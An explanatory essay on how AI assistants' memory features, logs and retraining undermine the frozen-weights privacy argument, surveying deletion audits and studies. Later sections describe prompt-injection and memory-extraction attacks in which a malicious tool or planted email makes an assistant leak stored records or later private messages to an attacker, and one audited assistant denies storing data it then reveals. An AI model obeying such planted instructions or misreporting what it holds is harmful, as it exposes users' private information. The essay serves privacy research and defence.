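# What privacy assurances survive when deployed AI models gain memory and continual learning

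## Why frozen weights seemed to protect users, and what the argument leaves out

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts what text should come after the text it is given. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers that a developer adjusts by training the program on enormous quantities of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around LLMs. When someone types a question, the product runs the trained model to produce an answer, a step called inference. In nearly every product the weights are frozen, meaning that they don't change during inference.

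People have worried about what happens to the things they type into chatbots since these products appeared. Software developers reassured them that a chatbot cannot retain what they tell it, because the model's weights do not change while it answers. This is true of a model with frozen weights, but the argument now covers less of what happens to a conversation. Assistants keep notes about their users between chats, companies train later models on old conversations, and some systems learn continually while in use.

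Suppose a user asks an assistant to soften an email to her manager about moving a deadline. To help the assistant find the right tone, she adds that her doctor diagnosed her with multiple sclerosis last month and that nobody at work knows. The email doesn't need to mention her diagnosis.

People often disclose things this way. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied a sample from WildChat, a collection of one million conversations with OpenAI's GPT models that users agreed to share in return for free access. An automatic detector found names, organisations, email addresses or other identifying details in over 70% of queries, and in about half of translation requests, even though WildChat's curators had already tried to remove such details. Almost 15% of queries touched a sensitive subject outside the usual categories of identifying detail, such as drug use or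 sexual preferences. These percentages are rough, because the detector wrongly flagged some computer code as web addresses and free access may have attracted riskier requests than a paid account would. The gap in detection matters more here than the exact percentages, because a filter that looks for names and account numbers can easily miss the name of a disease.

### The argument and its missing premise

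In March 2023, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre addressed a common fear that a model might learn from one person's prompts and give the information to somebody else. In *ChatGPT and large language models*, two of the centre's technical directors, David C and Paul J, wrote that models did not "as of writing" absorb queries in this way. A year later, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) gave the clearest public version of the argument in *Training is not the same as chatting*.

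Willison described LLMs as "stateless function calls", meaning that they compute an output from their input and keep nothing afterwards. At every turn of a chat, the product resends the whole conversation to the model along with the newest message. A new chat starts without the old conversation. Willison had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to "train" a better bot, and told them they had wasted their time.

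To support the claim about weights, Willison quoted Jason D. Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Clinton wrote that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same model file, which "never changes and is immutable once loaded". The longer quotation, which Willison (2024) had posted that April, responded to complaints that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Clinton argued that the model could not have drifted because the files were identical. The description also applies reasonably well to privacy, since a file that no server writes to cannot store a user's diagnosis. But this is one engineer's account of one company's models in the spring of 2024.

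Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The weights do not change during inference.
2. Each answer depends only on the weights, on the context (all the text the model receives for that answer) and on some randomness in the choice of words.
3. Neither another user's context nor the same user's next chat contains anything from this conversation.
4. So nothing from this conversation can reach another user's answers or the next chat.

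People who repeat the argument usually leave out step 3, though much depends on it. Let θ be the weights, x′ a later context and y′ the later answer, which the model draws from a probability distribution p_θ(y′ | x′). Let d be the diagnosis. If d played no part in producing θ or assembling x′, then y′ can contain d only through a guess or a coincidence. That reasoning is valid, but its conditions fail if a product puts d into x′ or a provider replaces θ with new weights trained on d. Somebody can also read d directly, without asking the model anything, regardless of what y′ contains.

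Step 1 holds only at the moment of use. Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in a footnote to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that further training could change the weights later, so it is more precise to call a model fixed at the moment somebody uses it. Operators also choose whether to freeze a model's weights. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that updated in real time from what users wrote to it. Users corrupted its behaviour in less than 24 hours and Microsoft took it down, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025).

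Step 2 has a narrow exception. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed under strong assumptions that, in some model designs, requests a server processes together can affect one another.

Step 3 stopped being generally true once products acquired memory. Willison, writing just after ChatGPT gained this feature, explains it as a prompting trick in which the bot records a short note and the product inserts it into later contexts.

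Willison's position was more careful than the slogan people took from it. Under the heading "Reasons to worry anyway", he pointed out that many providers' terms let them improve their models with customers' usage, and that users who want to refuse often have to find the setting themselves. Providers probably log prompts for a time to deal with abuse and legal compliance, and a breach could expose these logs. Willison doubted that companies train their next model on every conversation, since they do not want low-quality or private text in the training data, but he conceded that nobody outside could be sure. David C and Paul J had written more bluntly in 2023 that providers store queries and will "almost certainly" use them for development at some point.

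The core claim is still current. Microsoft tells business customers of its Foundry service that "The models are stateless", and the lawyers Loomba and Leong write in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026) that chatting "almost never" changes the underlying model. But in interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some people thought a chatbot's memory lasted for a single dialogue, while others thought it was an extension of the training data. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching stored text and adding it to the model's input.) People in the first group would open a new chat to reset the assistant, which worked completely before memory features arrived. With memory switched on, a diagnosis mentioned in the old chat may carry over into the new one.

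### Where the diagnosis can persist

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, proposes replacing the question of whether a model remembers its user with the questions of where a given product stores information, how it reuses that information, and under what policy. Lin separates the weights, the context and everything external to the model, including user profiles and logs. For privacy, it helps to separate profiles from logs, because a profile takes effect when it is put back into the model's context, whereas a log can do harm with no model involved. The diagnosis can then persist in four places: the weights, the context, a user profile and a log.

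A user's information stays in the context for as long as the email chat lasts, because the product resends the conversation, or a summary of it, with every message. Servers also cache intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess the same text at each turn. According to *Learning to Remember* (2026), these caches usually hold information only for the current or cached session, unless an engineer deliberately saves it elsewhere.

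The assistant may also write the diagnosis to a memory store, a set of records outside the weights that the product inserts into later contexts. The note might be specific ("has multiple sclerosis") or mention only a health problem. Loomba and Leong stress that such records typically sit in identifiable, searchable storage. That makes them easier to find and correct than anything in the weights, but also easier to steal.

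The third place is the provider's logs, which are its stored records of prompts and answers. The Microsoft documentation page that describes the model as stateless also describes optional features that save message history, and a separate store where authorised employees can review conversations flagged by an abuse-detection system. These descriptions are consistent because statelessness is a property of the model, and the storage belongs to the service around it.

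Finally, the email chat cannot change the model's weights, but if the provider later trains on the logged conversation, the diagnosis can end up in the next model's weights.

A fact can be stored in several of these places at once, often as a derived copy such as a summary or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that lets software search text by meaning. Deleting the chat from the screen does not by itself remove the copies.

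### Who might learn of it

The user in the example cares a good deal about who learns of the diagnosis, because her manager finding out would harm her differently than a reviewer on another continent reading about it. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort privacy incidents partly by who ends up seeing the data, from innocent users to legal proceedings. Most of what a user might fear involves one of five parties.

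| Party | How the diagnosis could reach them | Do frozen weights prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other users | The model outputs it in somebody else's chat | Yes, as long as nobody trains on the conversation or puts it into that chat's context |
| Outside attackers | They break into the logs, the memory store or her account | No |
| Connected tools | The assistant includes it in a search, a calendar entry or a message to another service | No |
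| The provider | Staff or contractors read it, or a company that buys the provider inherits it | No |
| Courts | A judge orders the provider to keep conversations or hand them over | No |

Connected tools are the newest of these. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, observe that a conversation with an early chatbot "left no state" and used no outside data, so a provider could protect privacy by filtering only the final answer. That filter is not enough for an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks in several steps with software tools, because the agent can reveal the diagnosis in a database query or in the text it passes to a tool before it writes an answer.

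Researchers have studied these risks unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 92% dealt with memorization of training data or cryptographic protection of chats. A count of papers measures research interest, so it can't show that the neglected risks are larger. It may help explain why "is it in the weights?" became the standard privacy question.

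### How researchers test what the weights hold

That question still needs an answer once providers train on conversations, and researchers have a small vocabulary for it.

Memorization is the retention of particular training examples in the weights. Lemley and Cooper describe a memorized example as a specific sequence from the training data to which the model gives an unusually high probability, like a weighted die that lands on three 95% of the time. If a model had memorized the email chat, the first half of the user's sentence about her doctor would make the second half much more likely than any other plausible ending. Most training text has a much weaker effect on the model, so we can learn little about one person's sentence from a statement about the model in general.

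Researchers can't see memorization by looking at a model's weights, so they look for it in outputs. Extraction means getting a system to output specific data that it was trained on or has stored. A long verbatim passage from a private training document is strong evidence of memorization, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out, because a commercial product may filter its outputs and hide what the weights contain.

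Membership inference tries to determine only whether a particular record was in the training data. One simple method uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a given text. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so an attacker who already has a record can guess that it was in the training data if its loss falls below some threshold. The attacker can learn something damaging without recovering any new text. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where taking part reveals the diagnosis.

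A canary is a unique made-up string that an auditor plants in training data, such as an invented patient's record containing a random sixteen-digit number. If the model outputs that number, the planted record is the only plausible source. Canaries let auditors test for leaks without using real people's secrets, and they also work on memory stores.

### Four kinds of assurance

When a company or a researcher tells the user that her diagnosis is safe, the statement can rest on very different grounds.

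An architectural assurance means that the system cannot do the harmful thing. Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle AI requests too large for a phone, on the principle that guarantees are strongest when they are "entirely technically enforceable". According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers have no general-purpose logging mechanism and discard their storage encryption keys at each restart. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the same requirements apply now that the system also runs on Google's cloud. Frozen weights also give an architectural assurance, but only for inference, because the software that serves the model does not write to the model file. The provider can still load a different file later.

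A mathematical assurance is a proven bound. The main example is differential privacy, which limits how much one record or person can change what a computation releases. NIST notes that the definition directly implies a bound on the success of membership inference, and that bound applies even to attacks nobody has invented yet. But the proof covers only the computation it describes. A provider could train with differential privacy and still keep the original conversation in a log, which the proof doesn't cover. The provider also chooses how strict the privacy limit is.

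Empirical assurance comes from attacks that have failed so far. It is weaker than a proof, since the next attack may do better, but the attacks test the system as built. A proof sets a maximum on leakage that is often far above actual leakage, while a successful attack sets a minimum. NIST therefore recommends auditing alongside the theory.

Every other protection is contractual, meaning that the provider promises not to do something it could do. Meta promises developers who use its Llama API that it does not train its models on their prompts or on the answers. Meta's *Llama API Data Commitments* also reserve the right to use that material to enforce its usage policy and to comply with legal obligations, so the promise offers little protection against a court order. Outsiders can seldom check promises of this kind. Apple makes this point about services that claim not to log user data. Apple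 is promoting an alternative, but Willison, who had nothing to sell, had already reached much the same view of training promises. Customers who spend enough can, according to Willison, sign contracts that stop a provider from changing its terms, but a person who wants help with one email has to accept the published terms.

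## What memory stores record, show and delete

A memory store can carry the diagnosis from the email chat into a later conversation without changing the model's weights. Companies publish few details of how they build these stores, but *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models the general design as a pipeline that writes information down after a session, retrieves relevant pieces when a new question arrives, and gives them to the model with the question.

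### From one chat to the next

Suppose the user wrote her email in March and in June asks the same assistant to plan a hiking weekend for her team. The diagnosis can reach the new chat as follows.

1. The product selects what to keep. Software, often the chat model itself, picks out facts that look useful for later. The deadline in the email will soon pass, but a chronic illness will matter for years.
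2. It writes a record to storage outside the model, such as "User has multiple sclerosis; colleagues don't know."
3. It may summarize this record together with others. The summary is a derived copy and can outlive the original.
4. A smaller model turns each stored text into an embedding. Texts with related meanings get lists of numbers that point in similar directions.
5. The hiking request gets an embedding too, and the product compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity, cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖), where q is the embedding of the request and m is the embedding of a record. It equals 1 when the two point the same way and is close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The product takes the k records with the highest scores.
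6. It inserts those records into the context, ahead of the request.

The record about the diagnosis may well score highly, since hiking and physical health are related subjects. The model then receives a context x′ that contains the diagnosis d and draws its answer from p_θ(y′ | x′). The weights θ are still the same as in March, but the privacy conclusion fails. An engineer could compare the model files from March and June, find them identical, and still not know whether the assistant will propose a shorter route "because of your MS". If the user forwards that plan to her team without reading it closely, she will reveal her diagnosis to them.

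### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users see and delete

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes called saved memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that has since superseded it, in which a background process reads many past chats and keeps rewriting a combined description of the user. For example, it rewrites a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore to say that the trip has happened. OpenAI released the current version first to paying subscribers in the US, on 4 June 2026 according to iClarified's *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT* (2026).

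Users see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about them. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that this summary is a high-level view and may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". Memory can also draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources behind an answer, but that list may be incomplete too. So if the user finds no mention of multiple sclerosis in her memory summary, she can't conclude that ChatGPT has no access to that information.

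Deleting the diagnosis takes several steps because OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats. If she deletes only the email chat, a saved memory made from it stays, and if she deletes only the saved memory, ChatGPT may draw on the chat again. OpenAI therefore tells users to delete both and to remove the information from the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" button reduces later references but doesn't delete the information from where it is stored. Turning memory off doesn't delete the chats either, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if she turns it back on.

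There are also delays. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. When a user switches off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, OpenAI schedules what it derived from them for deletion within 30 days. (Remembered information can also feed model training on personal accounts, unless the user has switched that off.)

OpenAI is stricter with medical customers than with private users. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the new memory is off by default, and OpenAI does not cover it under the contract that US healthcare organisations need before they share patient data with a supplier. OpenAI tells these customers not to enter protected health information while using the feature. It does not give that instruction to private users who enter health information, and only advises them to review their settings and choose a non-personalized temporary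 chat.

Claude's memory is easier to inspect. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics during a chat, and the settings list everything it has saved. Users can edit, delete and export the entries. By default, Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user who wants recipes to account for a gluten allergy has to switch sensitive topics on, and then sees a notice each time Claude saves one. Claude never saves government ID numbers or immigration status, even on request.

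Under these rules the diagnosis should stay out of Claude's memory. But the email chat is still in the user's history, and on paid plans Claude can search past chats through a separate feature that is on by default. Anthropic designed that search to skip chats that used linked financial accounts, but describes no similar exclusion for chats about health. Claude could therefore find the diagnosis through a search even though no memory entry contains it.

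Anthropic has also reversed its rule on deletion. The older version of Claude's memory, which Syracuse University says reached all users in March 2026, kept a running summary, and deleting a chat removed its contents from that summary within 24 hours. In the new system, in place by that autumn, deleting a chat leaves the memory entries made from it, and the user has to delete those separately. The switch for organisations changed too. According to the August 2026 version of Anthropic's help page, an owner who turned memory off permanently deleted every member's entries. By November, turning memory off left the entries in storage, and members could not view or delete them until an owner turned it back on.

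When Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested Google's Gemini for *FORGETMENOT* in the summer of 2026, their accounts showed no list of memories. Google's documentation described an option to delete all memories, but they did not have it, so they deleted the whole activity history instead.

ChatGPT's temporary chats and Claude's incognito chats avoid most of these problems because they create no memories for users to find and delete later. But users have to choose this kind of chat at the start, and people often mention an illness without planning to.

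### Who decides what goes in

OpenAI used to present memory as something users direct. On its help page from around February 2026, it told users "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers" and suggested they teach ChatGPT new facts by stating them in chat. OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT might save useful details unasked. Two studies of donated data have measured how often ChatGPT saves memories at a user's request and how often it does so unasked.

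For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the US, who had used their right under EU data protection law to get a copy of their data. The copies contained 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the participants. For each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember" or "note that". They found such phrases for 84 entries (4.1%). ChatGPT had created the rest without an explicit request from the user.

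The trigger words they list are all English, and many participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the method could have missed some requests. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and found that users had requested 4.64% of the updates. The result is probably reliable for the system they studied, since two different groups of users and two different searches gave nearly the same answer. It doesn't show that users objected to the other 95%, because someone who mentions her job may be glad not to explain it again.

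Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label each memory entry and found that 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it. About 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health, and 35% of participants had some health information in memory. OpenAI's documentation had said that it trained ChatGPT not to save such information unless asked. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o's labels matched human annotators' labels only 74% of the time.

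The same study found psychological information in 52% of entries, and these labels were more reliable, with 93% agreement. But the definition is broad, covering any reference to a person's mental states, and 73% of the entries that qualified recorded a "desire", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. One psychological memory records that a user compared their own hair to a basket of bananas, and another describes a user's fear of failure in career decisions.

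GPT-4o classified 77% of the entries as repeating or paraphrasing the user's words, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of that 9% probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That inference is harmless, but if a user asks about a disease, the same kind of inference could record a relative's illness as the user's own.

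Zaman and Hoque's risk scores suggest that about 18% of memory entries contain personal health data, well below the 41% they assigned to some category of health disclosure. Of the entries in that 41%, 62% fell into a category for details such as age, gender or occupation. The same labelling model gave 82% of all entries its lowest risk score, which was meant for text with no personal health data. They rated almost the same share of memory entries (3.63%) and conversations (3.62%) as high or extreme risk, which doesn't support their claim that memory disproportionately retains the riskiest disclosures. They are more convincing when they argue that a record can outlast the condition it describes. In one anonymized example, a question about a current cough became a record of a user who "experiences a persistent dry cough". Someone reading that record months later couldn't tell that the cough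 had gone.

Dash and colleagues also tried to prevent such records by training open models to rewrite a question before the user sends it. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test on 36 questions, human annotators judged at least 95% of the rewritten versions more private, and about nine in ten still produced a useful answer. The test was small, but it suggests that people can often get the same help while disclosing less.

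Outsiders would struggle to repeat either count today. Both studies used the older saved memories, which were listed individually in the data users can download. According to Zaman and Hoque, ChatGPT's default system now hides individual entries, and as far as they could tell, the download no longer includes them.

### What summaries remove and what deletion leaves

Donated data can show what a product saved, but it can't easily show how the design of a memory store affects what someone could extract from it, so Chen and colleagues built their own test cases. They took 500 cases from LongMemEval, a collection of long chat histories with questions that a system can answer only by remembering the user. They planted three canaries in each case, in the form "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". There are about 5.6 billion possible codes, so a correct guess is practically impossible.

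They measured three things. Personalization recall is the share of questions about the user that the system answers correctly. The adversarial extraction rate is the share of canaries that appear word for word in its answers when somebody tries to get them out:

AER = (1 / |C|) · Σ 1[c appears in r_c], summed over all canaries c in the set C,

where r_c is the answer to the probe for canary c, and 1[…] counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Some probes asked for the code directly, some asked what the system recalled about the user, and some posed as a developer requesting a dump of its data. The forgetting residue score is the same extraction rate measured again after a request to forget. Chen and colleagues calculate it separately for original records and for summaries, and report the worse of the two.

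With Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, a store of unedited user messages had a recall of 0.57 and an extraction rate of 0.73, averaged over the settings tested. Retrieving six records instead of one raised recall from 0.46 to 0.66 and extraction from 0.47 to about 0.90, which helped both the user and the attacker. When the system stored only key facts from each session, average extraction fell from 0.73 to 0.29, while average recall fell only from 0.57 to 0.52. With GPT-4o-mini, the same change reduced extraction from 0.70 to 0.28 and recall from 0.59 to 0.54.

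How well summarizing protects privacy depends on what the secret is. A summarizer tends to drop a random code because it has no meaning. Chen and colleagues make the same point in their appendix, where recall of exact strings fell as summaries got shorter but recall of ordinary facts barely changed. "Has multiple sclerosis" is an ordinary fact, and the kind that a summary of key facts is meant to keep. Counting exact matches would also miss an answer that described the illness in other words. The drop from 0.73 to 0.29 is therefore evidence about passwords and account numbers, but very weak evidence about diagnoses.

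The deletion experiment was smaller, with 50 cases. When the system kept summaries and deleted only the original record, the residue on Gemma was 0.21, exactly the same as when it deleted nothing. On GPT-4o-mini it was 0.22. The original had gone, but the summary still held the code in about a fifth of cases. Three other methods brought the residue to zero on both models:

- deleting the record and writing a new summary from the cleaned text
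- removing the secret from every copy
- replacing it everywhere with a marker that reads "[REDACTED]"

Finding zero leaks is not very surprising, because once no copy contains a random code, the model has nowhere to get it from. The 50 cases without a leak also can't rule out a rare one. By the usual rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of trials), the true rate could still be as high as 6%. The figure of about 0.2 is more useful, but it is probably too low for a diagnosis. It could not be higher because the summaries had already dropped most of the codes. If summaries nearly always keep a fact, deleting only the original would nearly always leave a copy. Chen and colleagues did not test whether someone could recover information from leftover embeddings or caches.

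### An audit of five products

Outsiders can't inspect commercial memory stores, so they can test them only by telling a product something and asking for it back. Jarin and colleagues did this with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026, using free accounts. They invented two people and gave each of them 83 attributes, from blood type and home address to drug use and the death of a parent. They preferred unusual values, which a product would be less likely to produce from general knowledge.

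In the ordinary chats, the invented users mentioned these facts while getting help with tasks such as emails or budgets, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the other condition, they pasted in a text about themselves that happened to contain words like "remember", then asked for help with it. The user in the example could easily do the same by pasting in her own notes with a line saying "remember to ask the neurologist about fatigue". An attacker could also plant such words.

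Pasted cues increased what the products stored. With them, the auditors could find 65.1% of attributes in Copilot, up from 39.8%, and 47.0% in Claude, up from 31.3%. Claude had kept no identifiers from the ordinary chats, but after the pasted texts it held half of them, including phone numbers and legal names. ChatGPT stored the most both with and without the pasted texts. From the ordinary chats alone, it kept 80.7% of all attributes and 91% of health attributes.

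The auditors compared what users see with what a product holds. They deleted the chat history but kept the memories, looked at the visible list, and then asked about each attribute by name. These questions recovered a larger share of the attributes than the list showed, by an average of 21 percentage points after ordinary chats and 25 points after pasted texts. Finally, the auditors deleted the memories too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

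| Product | Recoverable but not visible, ordinary chats (points) | Recoverable but not visible, pasted text (points) | Correct answers after deletion, ordinary chats | Correct answers after deletion, pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31.3 | 34.9 | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 30.1 | 42.2 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 34.9 | 18.1 | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Replika | 9.6 | 28.9 | 13.4% | 17.8% |

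The table shows the results Jarin and colleagues report for specific questions. They also tried more devious prompts, such as claiming an emergency or setting a task that needed the fact. Gemini leaked 2.9% in response to these after ordinary chats and deletion, so they conclude that all five products leaked something. Leakage after deletion, averaged over both kinds of prompt and both conditions, was 2.1% for Claude, 3.7% for Gemini, 10.4% for Copilot, 15.4% for Replika and 17.8% for ChatGPT.

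The gap for ChatGPT is consistent with OpenAI's statement that its summary is incomplete. OpenAI also suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, but that general question worked even less well than reading the list. After ordinary chats, its recovery rate for attributes was 39.8 points lower than that of the specific questions. A user would have to ask about multiple sclerosis by name to find out whether ChatGPT had retained it, and even then a denial could be wrong. In one of the audit's examples, Copilot denied storing a birth date and then gave it in response to a different prompt.

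### How far to trust the deletion result

Some correct answers after deletion could be lucky guesses. A few of the 83 attributes, such as gender or marital status, have only a handful of likely values, and Jarin and colleagues report no control account that had never received the facts. Suppose a product really retains a share r of the attributes and guesses the others correctly at a rate g. The observed leakage L is then

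L = r + (1 − r)g, which gives r = (L − g) / (1 − g).

For ChatGPT after ordinary chats, L is 0.267. If ChatGPT guessed right 5% of the time, r would be about 0.23, and at 10% it would be about 0.19. Guessing would explain all of L only if it were right 26.7% of the time, which is implausible. For Claude, L is 0.006, so guessing right just 0.6% of the time would explain all of it.

After deletion, ChatGPT still produced details about one persona that it was unlikely to have guessed: ulcerative colitis, the approval of a work visa and an estrangement from parents.

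After the auditors deleted the memories Copilot had formed from the pasted texts, it answered only 1.9% of the specific questions correctly, so its guessing rate on these personas can't have been much higher than that. Guessing therefore doesn't account for the 23.8% it answered correctly after ordinary chats and deletion. Accuracy fell from 33.3% to 1.9% after deletion in the pasted-text condition, but only from 24.8% to 23.8% in the ordinary-chat condition. A deletion that had not yet gone through would explain this difference, and so would a change to the product between the two runs.

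Timing is the bigger problem. The auditors waited 48 hours to allow for delays the companies acknowledge, but OpenAI may take up to 30 days to delete what it has derived from past chats. (It also keeps logs of deleted memories for 30 days, but logs kept for debugging need not affect anyone's answers.) The audit shows that facts remained recoverable two days after users had done what they could to delete them, but it can't show whether they would still have been recoverable after a month. Repeating the questions on day 31, and also asking them from an account that was never given the facts, would resolve most of the uncertainty.

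The products were also changing during the test. OpenAI began releasing its new memory that June, and Anthropic was replacing Claude's system at around the same time, so it is unclear which version each account had. If a ChatGPT account already had the new memory, clearing the old list of saved memories may not have cleared everything the background process had built. For Gemini, the auditors never managed to use the control meant for clearing memory. The test used only two personas and free accounts, so its ranking of the five products is weak evidence of how they compare today. There is much stronger evidence that users can't confirm a deletion by checking their settings, because the visible lists already left out so much before anyone deleted anything.

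The assistant may also disclose a leftover memory to someone other than that user. Jarin and colleagues tested this with Gemini, the only one of the five that sent emails on its own during their experiments. They left its memory on and prompted it to email an outside address, counting a leak only if the email arrived and contained a fact that nobody had mentioned in the current chat. Gemini disclosed the targeted fact in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once. Identifiers leaked at a rate of about 10%. Health information leaked more often, and the recipient was told of one persona's anaemia, her emergency procedure after a miscarriage, and her blackouts from drinking.

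## How stored memories reach other people and tools

Companies that store memories generally keep each user's records separate from everyone else's. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, attribute the same basic design to OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0, which sells memory software. Each record carries its owner's identifier, and a search from one account covers only that account's records. If a colleague of a user with multiple sclerosis asks his own assistant about the disease, the assistant searches only his records, which do not include the user's diagnosis.

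Isolation is an architectural assurance and should hold unless the software has a bug, but it only restricts which account can search M_u. The user's own assistant searches M_u routinely, and it may also read email from strangers, call outside tools and write to other people. Someone who can influence the assistant, or just correspond with it, may therefore learn what M_u contains without access to the account.

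### Asking an agent for its memories

Some agents separate their users less strictly. A hospital might run one assistant for all its staff and save their past requests in a shared store for the assistant to use as examples. Anyone with an ordinary account could then send questions that make the assistant retrieve and repeat other people's saved requests.

Researchers have built several attacks for this setting, in which the attacker sees only the assistant's answers. Each question contains words on some topic, which determine what the search returns, and an instruction to disclose the results. According to Gao and colleagues, the attacks differ mainly in how they choose topics. MEXTRA, by Wang and colleagues, generates them with GPT-4, while other attacks base them on the records they have already recovered. *ADAM* estimates what kinds of data the store holds and picks the questions that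 should reveal the most, with a success rate of 100% in the best case. Wizwand's *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on EhrAgent (test)*, an online table of results for a medical records agent, ranks ADAM above MEXTRA on all four models listed, for example by 80 to 55 on ChatGPT-4. The scores aren't clearly explained, so the ranking is more useful than the numbers.

Isolation defeats this kind of attack, because the attacker's questions retrieve only the attacker's own records. The attacks also do badly when researchers move them to settings where the records are out of reach. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) let ADAM send only ordinary task requests to other people's assistants, and it scored 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Gao and colleagues adapted MEXTRA to work through a tool that the victim's assistant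 uses, it recovered 3.0% of the records. They then designed an attack specifically for tools, and it recovered far more.

### Malicious tools

Suppose the user connects her assistant to a weather service run by a stranger. The developer can change what the service returns afterwards, and every reply goes into her assistant's context. The agents that Gao and colleagues studied also use the latest text to arrive as the query for the next memory search, so the weather service can steer searches of M_u from inside the user's own account. Its replies also get the assistant to call the service again and include the retrieved records in the request, all without one account searching another account's records.

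Gao and colleagues filled a victim's memory with 200 medical records from a public dataset. With 200 requests that called the malicious tool, their attack recovered 80.0% of the records from an agent running GPT-5-mini, 75.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.0% with a DeepSeek model. That is a lot of calls to one tool, but with only 20, separated by ordinary conversation, the attack still recovered 47.0%, 42.0% and 30.0%, respectively.

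In another test, the user called the tool only once. The attack planted an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory for that user, then recovered between 75.0% and 77.5% of the records over her next 200 everyday questions, asked in new sessions. Those questions were on the same topic as the planted instruction, so the assistant was likely to retrieve it. With questions on less similar topics, the attack recovered 42.0% of the records.

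Recovery was lower on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents, ranging from 29.5% to 67.5%. It exceeded 50% in only three of the six tests, although Gao and colleagues write that it did in most of them.

The paper did not test its attack on ChatGPT or Claude. The attack needs a product that automatically searches memory with a tool's reply, and the paper lists ChatGPT's memory among such systems. The tool would have much less control if the product searched with only the user's own words. The user might also notice that something was wrong, since the assistant properly answered only 61.5% of the requests in the 200-call test with GPT-5-mini. These results are good evidence that isolation alone doesn't protect memories from tools, but much weaker evidence of how often a particular product would leak.

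### Planted text

An attacker may be able to steal a user's private messages just by sending her an email, without her installing anything. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests this attack. When the assistant reads the email, it saves the attacker's hidden instruction to memory. The instruction has no effect until the user mentions her health, money, taxes, a legal case or her identity documents, perhaps months later. The assistant then emails her message to the attacker.

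The attacker receives the user's new message, so this attack can expose information that was never in the memory store. The store carries the attacker's instruction from one session to another. If a user asks her assistant about her multiple sclerosis, the attacker could learn of the diagnosis even if she had never let the assistant save anything about it.

Das and colleagues built a simulated email assistant with four kinds of memory and used an automated search to repeatedly improve the attacker's email. They then tested the best emails on new cases, using 60 runs to calculate each success rate. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker received all the personal details in the user's message. After 100 harmless sessions, attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini, depending on the kind of memory. Without memory, they succeeded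 in 5% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0% with GPT-5-mini.

Emails optimized for GPT-5-mini also worked on the larger GPT-5 in 70% of runs when the agent searched its old conversations, but they worked in no runs when it used Mem0's software. This doesn't show that GPT-5 with Mem0 is safe, because Das and colleagues could not afford to optimize emails against GPT-5 itself.

Newer models resist some attacks but not others. In *Is it my preference?* (2026), two older attacks leaked nothing from agents running two versions of GPT-5.6. A third, which disguises the attacker's text as trusted information, succeeded 22% and 37% of the time, and a new attack that works through social interaction succeeded 50% and 57% of the time. On DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.8, the new attack succeeded 68% to 74% of the time.

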